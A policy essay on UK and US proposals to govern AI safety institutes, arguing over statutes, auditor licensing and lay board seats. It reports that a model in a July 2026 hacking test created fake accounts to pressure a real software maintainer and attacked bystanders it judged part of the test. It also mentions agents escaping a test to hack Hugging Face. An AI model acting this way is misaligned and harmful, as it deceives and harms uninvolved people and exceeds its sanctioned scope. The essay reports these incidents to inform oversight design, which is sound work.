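Ministers at first seemed to be moving towards legislation. On 4 September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always ..." A week later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to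 any of them (Narayan, 2026).

On 30 November Andy Burnham read Byrne part of the institute's letter about AI companies using AI to build their next models. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI". In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the principles in his committee's report.

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Constantin, citing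 The Guardian, reports that officials also feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

Reynolds has a point about jurisdiction. Most companies that make the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, as Byrne's committee acknowledged. A British court would struggle to make a Californian company hand over an unreleased model. If the American government told the company to refuse, the company would probably obey it over the British government.

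But, as Byrne replied, Parliament can regulate what companies sell in Britain. An Act could forbid companies to offer a frontier model to British customers until the institute had tested it. Companies would have to weigh the burden of testing against the value of the British market, and many would presumably accept the test. If a company refused, British customers would not get its model and the institute might also lose early access to it, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

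One body can both test AI models and enforce rules on them, as the European Union's AI Office does. But the union's market is much larger than Britain's, so the office is a weak guide to how companies would respond to Britain acting alone. A sales ban would also do little about an open-weight model, because people could download it from abroad.

The White House's request makes the voluntary system look less safe than Reynolds suggested. Britain had cautiously avoided passing a law but lost access anyway. Ministers negotiated to get it back, and they may be right that a compulsory regime would have made that harder. Seventeen days is still a long time when the institute may have little time to test a model before its release. In the week before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for pre-release testing to become the norm.

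He objects to duties on companies, so his objection would not apply to an Act that gave the institute a governing board, reserved two seats for lay members and left testing voluntary. Developers might worry about more people seeing their secrets, but a board can oversee a testing programme without receiving the details of an unreleased model.

### Where lay seats would go

The proposals give decision-making power to different bodies. A lay member would want to be on the board of whichever body has it, whether the institute stays an adviser or a new regulator takes over the decisions.

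| Proposal | Who would have power over AI companies | Where a lay member could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's plan, 2024–25 | Not settled in public | The institute's board, if it had one |
| Tony Blair Institute | Existing regulators, with ministers or a new regulator possible later | The institute's board, unless a single office-holder ran it |
| ControlAI | The institute, as a regulator | The institute's board |
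| Lord Holmes's bill | Existing regulators, with an AI Authority checking for gaps | The authority's board, if the minister created one |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A single new regulator | The regulator's board |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Ministers on acceptable risk; a regulator could hold other powers | The regulator's board, if there was one |

Lay seats would fit more naturally at a separate regulator than at a statutory institute. Parliament has already reserved places for outsiders at bodies that license and discipline, such as the HFEA and the health regulators. Lay members could also take part more easily in the regulator's main work, because they could discuss a code of practice or a penalty in public, whereas much of what the institute knows about biological weapons would have to stay secret.

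A separate regulator would give the institute even less reason to change. Ministers could answer any request for lay members by pointing to the regulator, and the institute could remain a unit of the Cabinet Office with a board of advisers from machine learning and national security.

This would matter because the institute chooses what to test. Suppose it spends a year, for good reasons, testing for hacking and biological weapons risks, and nobody examines whether a popular model persuades lonely people to spend money they don't have. Maureen Fisk, who sits on the regulator's board, asks about such persuasion because it happened to a neighbour. The staff tell her there is no evidence of a problem, which is true because nobody has looked for any. She has no vote on what the institute does next.

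Drafters could deal with this by giving the regulator a right to commission tests and the money to pay for them. They could also require the institute to give written reasons for declining a request. Without a clause of this kind, the lay members would be judging evidence that officials in the Prime Minister's office had chosen to collect, so the regulator's main source of facts would not be independent.

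Combining the two bodies, as ControlAI proposed, would avoid that problem. One board could direct the testing and act on the results, so a lay member would have more influence there than under any other plan. It is also the plan most likely to make companies cautious about what they show the testers, and therefore the one a minister who shares Reynolds's view would be least likely to accept.

Turning the institute into an independent adviser with its own Act would meet less resistance. A lay member of its governing board could vote on the research programme and on what to publish. She could help make sure that, before a company released a model, the public knew what the testers had found, but she could not stop the release.

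## American bills that would write the centre into law

Between February and June 2026, members of Congress put forward four proposals to write the US centre into law. The one that has gone furthest, a House bill, would give the centre a statute, a bigger budget and a list of duties, and leave a single official in charge.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days from enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, which already houses the centre. The name is new, and the June text still has "Standards" instead of "Security" in one place.

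The Secretary, acting through NIST's director, would have three months to appoint a centre director with suitable experience. The bill does not require Senate approval, set a term of office or limit the grounds for dismissal. The Secretary could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, on salaries as high as the Vice President's.

The director's duties would include testing frontier systems from American companies and from foreign adversaries such as China, finding weaknesses such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and helping NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. American developers would submit their models under voluntary agreements, as they do now. The bill gives the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement power.

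A statute would still make some difference. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, changed the centre's name and purpose by announcement. Under the bill, a Secretary who wanted the centre to stop measuring national security risks would need Congress to amend the law. The director would also have a right to join White House discussions of AI policy, and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council.

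The bill would require NIST's director, acting through the centre's director, to define a "covered frontier system" within 180 days. Most of the testing would focus on systems of this kind. They could update the definition whenever they thought it appropriate. A narrow definition based on hacking and weapons would leave out a chatbot that was dangerous in some other way. A governing board might well want to make this decision, but under the bill nobody outside NIST would have a vote on it.

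### Whom the director would have to consult

For most of the centre's duties, the director would have to consult the White House science office, the Secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies. The director would also have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard or guideline.

Consulting developers makes sense because they know which standards they could follow and which would be useless. But the hospitals and schools that buy AI systems have useful knowledge too, and the bill does not give them the same right to be consulted. It also does not mention consumers or workers.

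Other outsiders could take part only in a programme of research on measuring what AI systems can do, which NIST would run in consultation with "relevant non-governmental entities", including developers. The illustrators' union that Joanne Teale represents is a non-governmental entity, and NIST might decide that it was relevant. Maureen Fisk, the school bus driver, would not qualify because she is an individual.

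An annual report to two committees of Congress would have to cover the director's consultation with agencies and developers, so legislators could see whom the director had asked and complain if the list was too short. This check is weak, but the centre currently has nothing like it.

### What the public would learn

The director would have to publish the centre's standards but could choose whether to publish its evaluations. The director could therefore lawfully continue to publish the faults the centre finds in Chinese models, as it did in 2026, while withholding those it finds in American models.

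The bill also protects information that companies hand over. The director could not publish a developer's information without its consent, and the information would be exempt from freedom of information requests. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. Without these protections, a company that volunteered for testing might give regulators evidence to use against it. But the protections also mean that a lay member of any future board would need a company's permission before telling the public much of what she had learned.

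### Five years of legal protection

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million.

The whole section would expire five years after becoming law. If the bill passed in early 2027, the centre would lose its statutory basis in early 2032, partway through the last year of authorised funding. A Secretary could presumably keep it going after that, as Secretaries do now, but the law would no longer protect its duties. ARIA's Act, by contrast, protects the British agency from dissolution for its first ten years.

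The bill would also let the Secretary study whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another agency of the Commerce Department or to become an agency in its own right. Any such study would go to Congress within 30 days, with recommendations on the centre's powers and funding.

The study is optional and covers only options within the Commerce Department. It would not have to consider an independent body or a governing board. A separate Commerce agency would have its own place in the department's budget and perhaps more attention from the Secretary. But it could easily have a single head who answers to the Secretary, as NIST does, so the move alone would not create any board seats.

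### The committee vote

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, members' main doubt was about funding. Obernolte called his bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it with the sponsors.

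Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the cap on expert staff. Roll Call mentions no amendment about who should direct the centre.

The interests of ordinary residents came up that day over a different bill, on measuring data centres' energy and water use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had wanted NIST to look at the effects on surrounding communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to pull the bill if she even offered her amendment, and she did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that nobody should assume an amendment would succeed.

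A proposal for public seats at the centre might well meet the same resistance. The bill has support from both parties partly because it imposes so few obligations, and a sponsor who wants a full House vote would have little reason to start an argument about who represents the public.

### The Senate bill's consortium

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, S. 3952) would give outsiders a more regular role. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February 2026. NIST's director would establish the centre within 90 days, and within 180 days would have to set up a consortium to support its work.

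The consortium would bring together people from universities, federal laboratories, companies of all sizes and "civil society with expertise in matters relating to artificial intelligence". The companies could include users of AI as well as developers. The director would have to consult the consortium at least once a quarter and report to Congress every year on what its members had contributed.

NIST already has a consortium, but it can decide how much attention to pay to the members. A legal duty to consult them four times a year would be an improvement, though NIST would still not have to follow their advice. The expertise requirement would also exclude anyone whose contribution was an ordinary person's view. A disability rights group that employed a specialist in algorithms would probably qualify, but a parents' association probably would not.

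Consortium members would also lack some of the most important facts, because the bill would let only the centre and the company concerned see material that the company had marked as confidential. The centre could release combined results with identifying details removed. A governing board inside the centre might be able to see more, but the bill does not create one.

The bill gives outsiders no say in choosing what the centre tests, but it does provide for public comment on other matters. The White House science office would have to invite comments before settling a list of government datasets for training AI, and seek public input on topics for research prizes. The National AI Advisory Committee would help select the prize topics.

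The sponsors based some of the bill's provisions on that committee's reports, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026). They also revised the bill to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan and what they called the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre.

The Senate bill does not authorise a specific sum for the centre. It would raise the number of technical experts NIST can hire under special rules from 15 to 30. Unlike the House bill, it sets no expiry date for the centre's legal basis.

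### Licences for private auditors

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much more ambitious bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives). They wanted comments from experts and the public before formally introducing it, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

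The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. The section on the centre would expire after three years.

In return for the extra money the centre would take on a new job, licensing the private firms that audit AI developers. The draft calls these firms independent verification organisations. The system would work like this:

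1. A firm that wants a licence sends the director a plan of how it would judge a developer's safety measures.
2. The director grants a licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue hires a licensed firm and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
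4. The firm reports to the director at least twice a year on whether the developer keeps its own safety rules and whether those rules are good enough.
5. The director can order extra audits, and must revoke the licence of a firm that loses its independence or whose methods become obsolete.

This is much closer to the work of British regulators with lay members, such as the HFEA and the health regulators, which also decide whether a professional deserves the public's trust.

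The standard auditors would apply is also only partly technical. They would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways.

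Suppose an auditor estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping somebody carry out an attack that would kill 20,000 people. On average that is

0.001 × 20,000 = 20 deaths.

The developer has good evidence that the model will speed up medical research and save 100 lives. By simple arithmetic, the benefits far outweigh the risk. Many people would still refuse to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of mass murder to save 100 patients, and their view is consistent with the definition. An expert in machine learning can improve the estimates of both the benefit and the risk, but has no special authority on how to weigh one against the other.

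In Britain, Liam Byrne's committee wanted the government to make such decisions. The American draft would leave the first judgment to a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. The licence is the main protection against a firm that is too lenient with its client.

A licensed auditor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the claimant could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few auditors would take on this work without some protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But if the public cannot sue a careless auditor afterwards, it has a stronger claim to be heard when the director grants licences.

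The draft would have the director take advice from expert panels, each covering one or more catastrophic risks. It does not reserve places on them for lay members, and its sections on the centre and the audits do not create a governing board. The federal rule that advisory committees be balanced would probably apply to the panels, but courts have let agencies fill technical committees with technical experts.

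Congress solved a similar problem differently in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditors turned out to have approved misleading accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect firms that audit listed companies. Exactly two of the board's five members must be or have been certified public accountants. Like the HFEA's schedule, this rule keeps the profession in a minority.

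A similar board could license AI auditors, with two seats for people from the AI industry and three for people from outside it. But the Act requires all five members of the accounting board to be prominent people who understand financial disclosure, so even those from outside the profession are not ordinary members of the public. Graham Pell, the retired finance director, might understand financial disclosure well enough but would struggle to show that he was prominent.

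### A duty to read companies' reports but not the public's

The draft treats members of the public as sources of information. The director would have to set up a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. The director would have to review every report from a frontier developer, but reviewing a report from a member of the public would be optional, because the draft uses "may" there instead of "shall".

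The difference is understandable, because a centre with few staff might receive thousands of complaints about chatbots that were merely rude. But someone in Maureen Fisk's position in the United States who reported something serious would have no right to have the report read or answered. A lay board member could ask how many public reports the staff had left unopened.

The public would have a firmer right to comment on the licensing rules. The general law on federal regulations requires agencies to publish most proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. Most people, unlike companies, don't have lawyers to write their comments. The draft would also require the director to consult stakeholders, including academics, the open-source community, and private and public bodies.

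### The FRONTIER Act and the power to stop a model

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, with four other members, turned the audit part of their draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The compulsory assessments of safety measures would now apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

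The bill moves licensing from the centre to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Expert panels would again advise on licences. The bill still provides for no board, no lay seat and no duty to review reports from the public. If both this bill and the AI Security and Innovation Act passed, the centre would be established in law as a testing body, while another part of the same department would do the work best suited to lay members.

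People outside the industry would learn more than they would under the centre's own bill. A developer would have to publish a summary of each assessment within 30 days, along with a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary or an attorney general could start a review of any redaction that seemed excessive, but a journalist or campaign group could not.

The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary the power, which British ministers lack, to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company was only using it internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

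The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. This makes sense in an emergency, since a board might take days to meet while a model spread. But by the time of renewal, after 90 days, a board would have had time to examine the evidence and vote. A second opinion would be valuable then because the Secretary might be under pressure from the company or the White House. The bill gives the developer a hearing and a route to court, and requires notice to Congress, but gives outsiders no part in the decision.

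States could not easily fill the gap either, because the bill would stop them from placing new obligations on developers to audit for catastrophic risk, disclose information about it, or report incidents. A state could still invite residents to discuss AI safety, but it probably could not set up a public panel with power over a developer's audits.

### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, listed that bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, another tracking page, listed the Senate bill as introduced, with no recorded votes.

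Obernolte had also introduced a large package with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in April (PYMNTS, *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill*, 2026). That package, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on the centre.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Part for outsiders | Money authorised | Legal basis expires | Last known stage |
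|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Director of the centre | Consultation with developers and some other organisations | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | After 5 years | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | NIST's director | Consortium with expertise, consulted quarterly | No sum for the centre | No date for the centre | Introduced; no votes by September |
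| Great American AI Act draft | Director of the centre | Consultation; expert panels on licences | $100 million a year, 2027–29, plus fees | After 3 years | Draft released for comment in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary for AI Security; Commerce Secretary for emergency orders | Expert panels on licences | No sum stated; fees for registration | No date | In committee in September |

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill in the next Congress, and could add a clause about a board when they do.

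The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That scepticism hurts the FRONTIER Act more than the bills that only put the centre into law. Reserving two seats for lay members would avoid this objection because it would require nothing of companies, but no sponsor has tried it.

### An independent agency

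Some proposals would move AI testing or regulation out of NIST. ControlAI, which wants the British institute to become a regulator, has proposed an independent agency for the United States, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national centre.

Independent agencies in American government are outside the departments that cabinet secretaries run. Some, such as NASA, have a single head. Others have a governing board, called a commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has five members whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same political party.

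That limit is the usual American way of making a commission representative. It keeps the President's party from taking every seat but does not bring in people from outside the field. Five nuclear engineers could satisfy it if two of them were Democrats. If Congress created an AI commission on this pattern, supporters of lay seats would need a second rule about members' occupations.

Moving the national centre out of NIST could free it from a host agency with many other interests, and perhaps make it easier to fund. The clause about its leadership would still determine whether anyone from outside the profession had a vote.

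### FINRA's public governors

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. His is the only one of these designs based on an organisation that reserves seats on its governing board for people from outside the industry.

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for most of its work.

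FINRA is a private association registered as a regulator under federal securities law; Congress did not create it by a separate Act. To register, an association must have rules that meet certain conditions, including that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and not be associated with a broker or dealer. FINRA's by-laws go well beyond this minimum by requiring public governors to outnumber industry governors.

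FINRA's by-laws define a public governor mainly by who cannot be one, as British law does for a lay member. A public governor cannot be FINRA's chief executive or an industry governor, and cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer. Industry governors include anyone who has worked for a broker or dealer within the past year.

A stockbroker who retired 13 months ago could therefore become a public governor of FINRA if no business ties remained, whereas under the HFEA's rule a doctor counts as an insider for life. FINRA's public governors have included academics, former regulators and former financial executives, who are closer to independent experts or business non-executives than to lay members.

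Copying these rules for AI would produce some odd results. Anita Rao, the university researcher on machine-learning security, would count as an insider under the HFEA's rule but as a public governor under FINRA's, because she does not work for an AI company. Under FINRA's rule, professors of computer science could fill every public seat. Maureen Fisk would also be eligible, but FINRA's board appoints its public governors on the advice of a nominating committee, and a board of specialists would be unlikely to think of her.

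The rules would deal better with a case like Matt Clifford's, because a public governor who took a job at Anthropic would become an industry governor and could not keep the public seat, regardless of any safeguards offered.

Frontier AI also has far fewer firms than stockbroking. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can discipline or lose one without much damage. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would supply a large part of an AI body's income, and their representatives on the board would be judging their own companies or their closest rivals. If membership were voluntary, a company that disliked a decision could threaten to leave.

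Congress could make membership compulsory, as it did in effect for brokers. The same Act could define a public governor and require that more than a year has passed since the person last worked for a developer. It could also reserve some public seats for people who have never worked in AI.

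## What lay members would decide at a testing institute

The case for putting lay members on an AI safety institute's governing board rests on four premises:

1. Lay members belong on public bodies that make value judgements, meaning decisions about what people ought to accept as well as about what is true.
2. AI safety institutes make such judgements.
3. A governing board would control them.
4. Lay members could take part in them even though many of an institute's papers are secret.

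A governing seat is much less valuable if any of these claims is false. If only the claim about boards is false, lay people might still do some good elsewhere, such as on an ethics panel.

### Why medical research has lay reviewers

Suppose a new migraine drug damages the liver of one patient in 5,000. A pharmacologist can measure that rate but has no special authority to decide whether fewer headaches justify the risk. Research ethics committees exist partly for this reason. Researchers who want to test a drug on volunteers must first satisfy a committee that the risks are reasonable and that the volunteers will understand them.

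American federal rules require each of these committees to have at least one member whose main concerns lie outside science, and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Britain's 2004 regulations on drug trials were stricter, requiring at least a third of a committee's members to be lay, and at least half of those lay members never to have been health professionals or helped run clinical research.

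These committees have a mixed record. Researchers who interviewed lay members of American committees report that many concentrate on the wording of consent forms and that some find the scientists intimidating. Better consent forms are useful, but their wording is a small part of deciding whether an experiment should go ahead.

The premise is also too broad. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, which can help savers at the expense of borrowers, and all nine of its members are specialists. Hardly anyone campaigns to add a lay member. The arrangement is tolerable because the Chancellor, an elected minister, sets the inflation target and leaves the committee to decide how to meet it.

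Experts can manage without lay colleagues when a minister has already made the value judgement and left them a technical problem. No minister has made that judgement for the UK institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in British AI policy in November 2026.

### Which risks to test

The UK institute started with a wide list of subjects. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted it to study privacy harms, psychological effects and systemic discrimination as well as weapons and hacking. The department also suggested that the institute might build platforms to collect people's views on risk and help set up a way for the public to report harm from AI.

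Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, took bias and freedom of speech off the list in February 2025. He told MPs his main reasons were that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that his department was already dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

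Specialists can check whether those abilities have grown, but that growth doesn't show how much attention other dangers deserve. A model that helps somebody make a weapon could contribute to a disaster that may never happen, while a biased system can do moderate harm every day, often to the same people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Deciding how much testing effort to move from one kind of harm to the other is a value judgement that computer science can't settle.

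Kyle's choice was still reasonable. A small institute may do better work on a few subjects than on many, and another body can test for bias. But that body was his own department, which Andy Burnham broke up 17 months later. A board member who had doubts in 2025 could have accepted the division of labour and asked for a yearly report on whether anyone was still testing for bias.

Even under its narrower remit, the AI Security Institute studies more than weapons and crime. Its home page features large experiments it published in *Science* on how chatbots change people's minds. The remit evidently leaves some room for choice, which a board could use.

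### Publication, terms with companies and grants

The department promised in 2023 that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with companies, other governments and the public, so somebody has to decide what is appropriate. Publishing a weakness warns the people who use a model, but it may also help criminals if the company has not yet fixed it. Security specialists can estimate how likely that is, but they have no special knowledge of how long the public should go without a warning.

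Lay members could help set a general rule for when to publish flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An institute's board could adopt a similar deadline for models and require the directors to explain any exception. The board could do this without reading each finding.

An institute's terms with developers involve a different trade. The UK institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and its founders planned for companies to lend it staff. In return for giving early access to a model, a company might want to read a report before publication, delay it or remove passages. Staff whose work depends on seeing the next model have an obvious reason to agree.

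On 30 November 2026 Byrne raised a case of this kind with the Prime Minister. He said Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those cuts may have protected real secrets. A board could accept such cuts and still require the institute to tell readers whenever a company removes something.

Grants call for less lay judgement than this, at least when the choice is between two technical projects. The computer scientists who advise the Alignment Project are the right people to compare two methods of making AI behave as intended. But the institute has also offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from problems such as deepfakes, and technical training doesn't determine how much money each programme should get. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical studies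 in Britain, puts members of the public on its funding committees alongside scientists.

This part of the work may shrink. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute against becoming a research funder, because they want its technical staff to focus on work only they can do. They would rather it helped British AI testing companies grow, for example by working out what the government should require when it buys such tests. They accept that this would need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". Helping these companies would also give the institute an interest in the success of an industry whose standards it helped to set, the sort of conflict that outside board members are supposed to notice.

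### The test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave several AI models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and some of them targeted real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which the institute published in October, describes the worst case. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure one of the people who maintain the project into accepting it. The attempt failed. The institute found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

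To measure the most the models could do, the institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some of the companies' safety filters, both of which were common practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, staff had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Models took action against outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's runs.

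The people who judged the risk acceptable would not bear it themselves. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, the maintainer had not consented and had no way of knowing that the test existed. The institute mentions no prior ethics review in its summary of the incident.

An ordinary research ethics committee might have let the test through anyway, because these committees review research on people and nobody had planned for a person to take part. In a similar case, University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human beings. The maintainers disagreed, and in April 2021 a leading Linux developer barred the university from contributing. To close this gap, an institute would have to send its reviewers every test that could reach outsiders,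 even when the outsiders were not the subject of the study.

It's hard to say whether a lay member would have prevented the incident. Maureen Fisk, the imagined school bus driver, would not have known that Mythos 5 was likely to deceive strangers, and the specialists did not foresee it either. She could have asked who else the models might encounter on the internet, and what would happen if a model bothered somebody. The staff might have given her a sensible answer based on older models and gone ahead.

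Later experiments make her question look more useful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Testers therefore cannot rely on the model to spare bystanders, and have to decide for themselves how much risk to impose on them.

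The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how staff make decisions about risk. It also planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These are the right organisations to repair a testing system, but none of them has the job of representing the bystanders.

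### The objection that the institute only advises

An opponent of lay seats can grant all this and reply that the institute still does not rule on anything. It cannot stop a release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Ministers and companies make the decisions, and they need accurate measurements from the institute. A lay member cannot improve a measurement of hacking skill any more than a measurement of rainfall. Her presence might even make the results easier to dismiss as opinion.

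This is a good reason to keep every board member, lay or expert, from voting on results. If the testers find that a model can break into a bank, a majority of the board should not be able to overturn that finding. It is a weaker reason to keep lay members out of decisions on what to measure. The July test also did not depend on anyone taking the institute's advice, because the institute itself connected the models to the internet.

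Advice can also become binding. The institute hopes that the best practice it is developing with companies will later inform formal technical standards. If a regulator or a large customer then required those standards, the choices the institute's staff made about acceptable risk would bind companies that never agreed to them.

British governments also include lay members on bodies that can only give advice. The Committee on Toxicity advises government departments on whether chemicals in food and other products are harmful. It can't ban a chemical, but its members include lay people as well as toxicologists.

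### What a board could take out of ministers' hands

A governing board would control less than the list of value judgements suggests. Kyle changed the institute's remit himself, and an Act that created a board could leave that power with the minister. Under such an Act, lay members could have objected to dropping bias from the remit but could not have voted to keep it. Nobody in Britain, including a board, would have had a vote on the White House's request to withhold models, or on the reversal that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October.

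The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to make the final decision on acceptable risk. A minister can weigh a dangerous finding against defence, trade and relations with Washington, which a part-time board member knows little about. Lay members also have no mandate. The minister would probably have appointed them, and two people chosen from a group of applicants cannot claim to speak for a country.

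This objection mostly succeeds on the largest questions, such as how much risk of a catastrophe Britain should accept. It works less well for the many smaller decisions that ministers never see. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, included the July incident in a written statement to the Commons on 7 September (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*), about six weeks after the institute discovered it. Parliament was on its summer break for much of that time. He was answerable for the test's internet settings, but probably nobody had asked him about them beforehand.

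A board could reserve decisions at that level for itself, for example by requiring staff to get its permission before connecting a model to the open internet with the safety filters off. Lay members would then have a vote on the rule but would not control it. On a board of twelve, two lay members would need five colleagues to vote with them for a majority.

A company may give the testers only a short time with a model before releasing it, so a board that meets every two months would be too slow to approve individual tests. A delay that left the model unexamined could do more harm than a bad decision.

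Ethics committees have faced the same problem. In March 2020 the RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments went from a draft plan to its first patient in nine days, including approval by an ethics committee. An institute's board could keep a small group on call, including one lay member, to answer urgent requests within a day or two. The board could also approve each type of routine test once and let staff run those tests without further approval.

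Such approvals would need a short life. Narayan told the Commons that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3.

If a board approved a type of test in January and didn't review it until the following January, it would by then be relying on a judgement about models that could manage tasks only a fifth as long as the newest models could. The staff made that mistake without a board, and a slow board could easily repeat it. It would be safer for permission to lapse whenever a much more capable model arrived.

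### State secrets and companies' secrets

The UK institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses. A board member deciding whether to run a test related to biological weapons might need to know what the test could reveal. If lay members had to leave the room for such items, the remaining members would learn to classify other awkward business the same way to keep lay members out of the discussion.

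There is a precedent for letting outsiders stay. In March 1997, after an official inquiry into American radiation experiments on people during the Cold War, President Clinton told federal agencies to tighten their rules on secret research on human subjects. The ethics board for a secret project was to include someone from outside the government with the necessary security clearance. A member who opposed approval could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science adviser.

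That member did not have to be lay, so a retired physicist could have filled the place. A jury is a closer comparison, because jurors are ordinary members of the public. In a terrorism trial in London in 2014, the jurors heard much of the evidence behind closed doors and could have gone to prison for repeating it.

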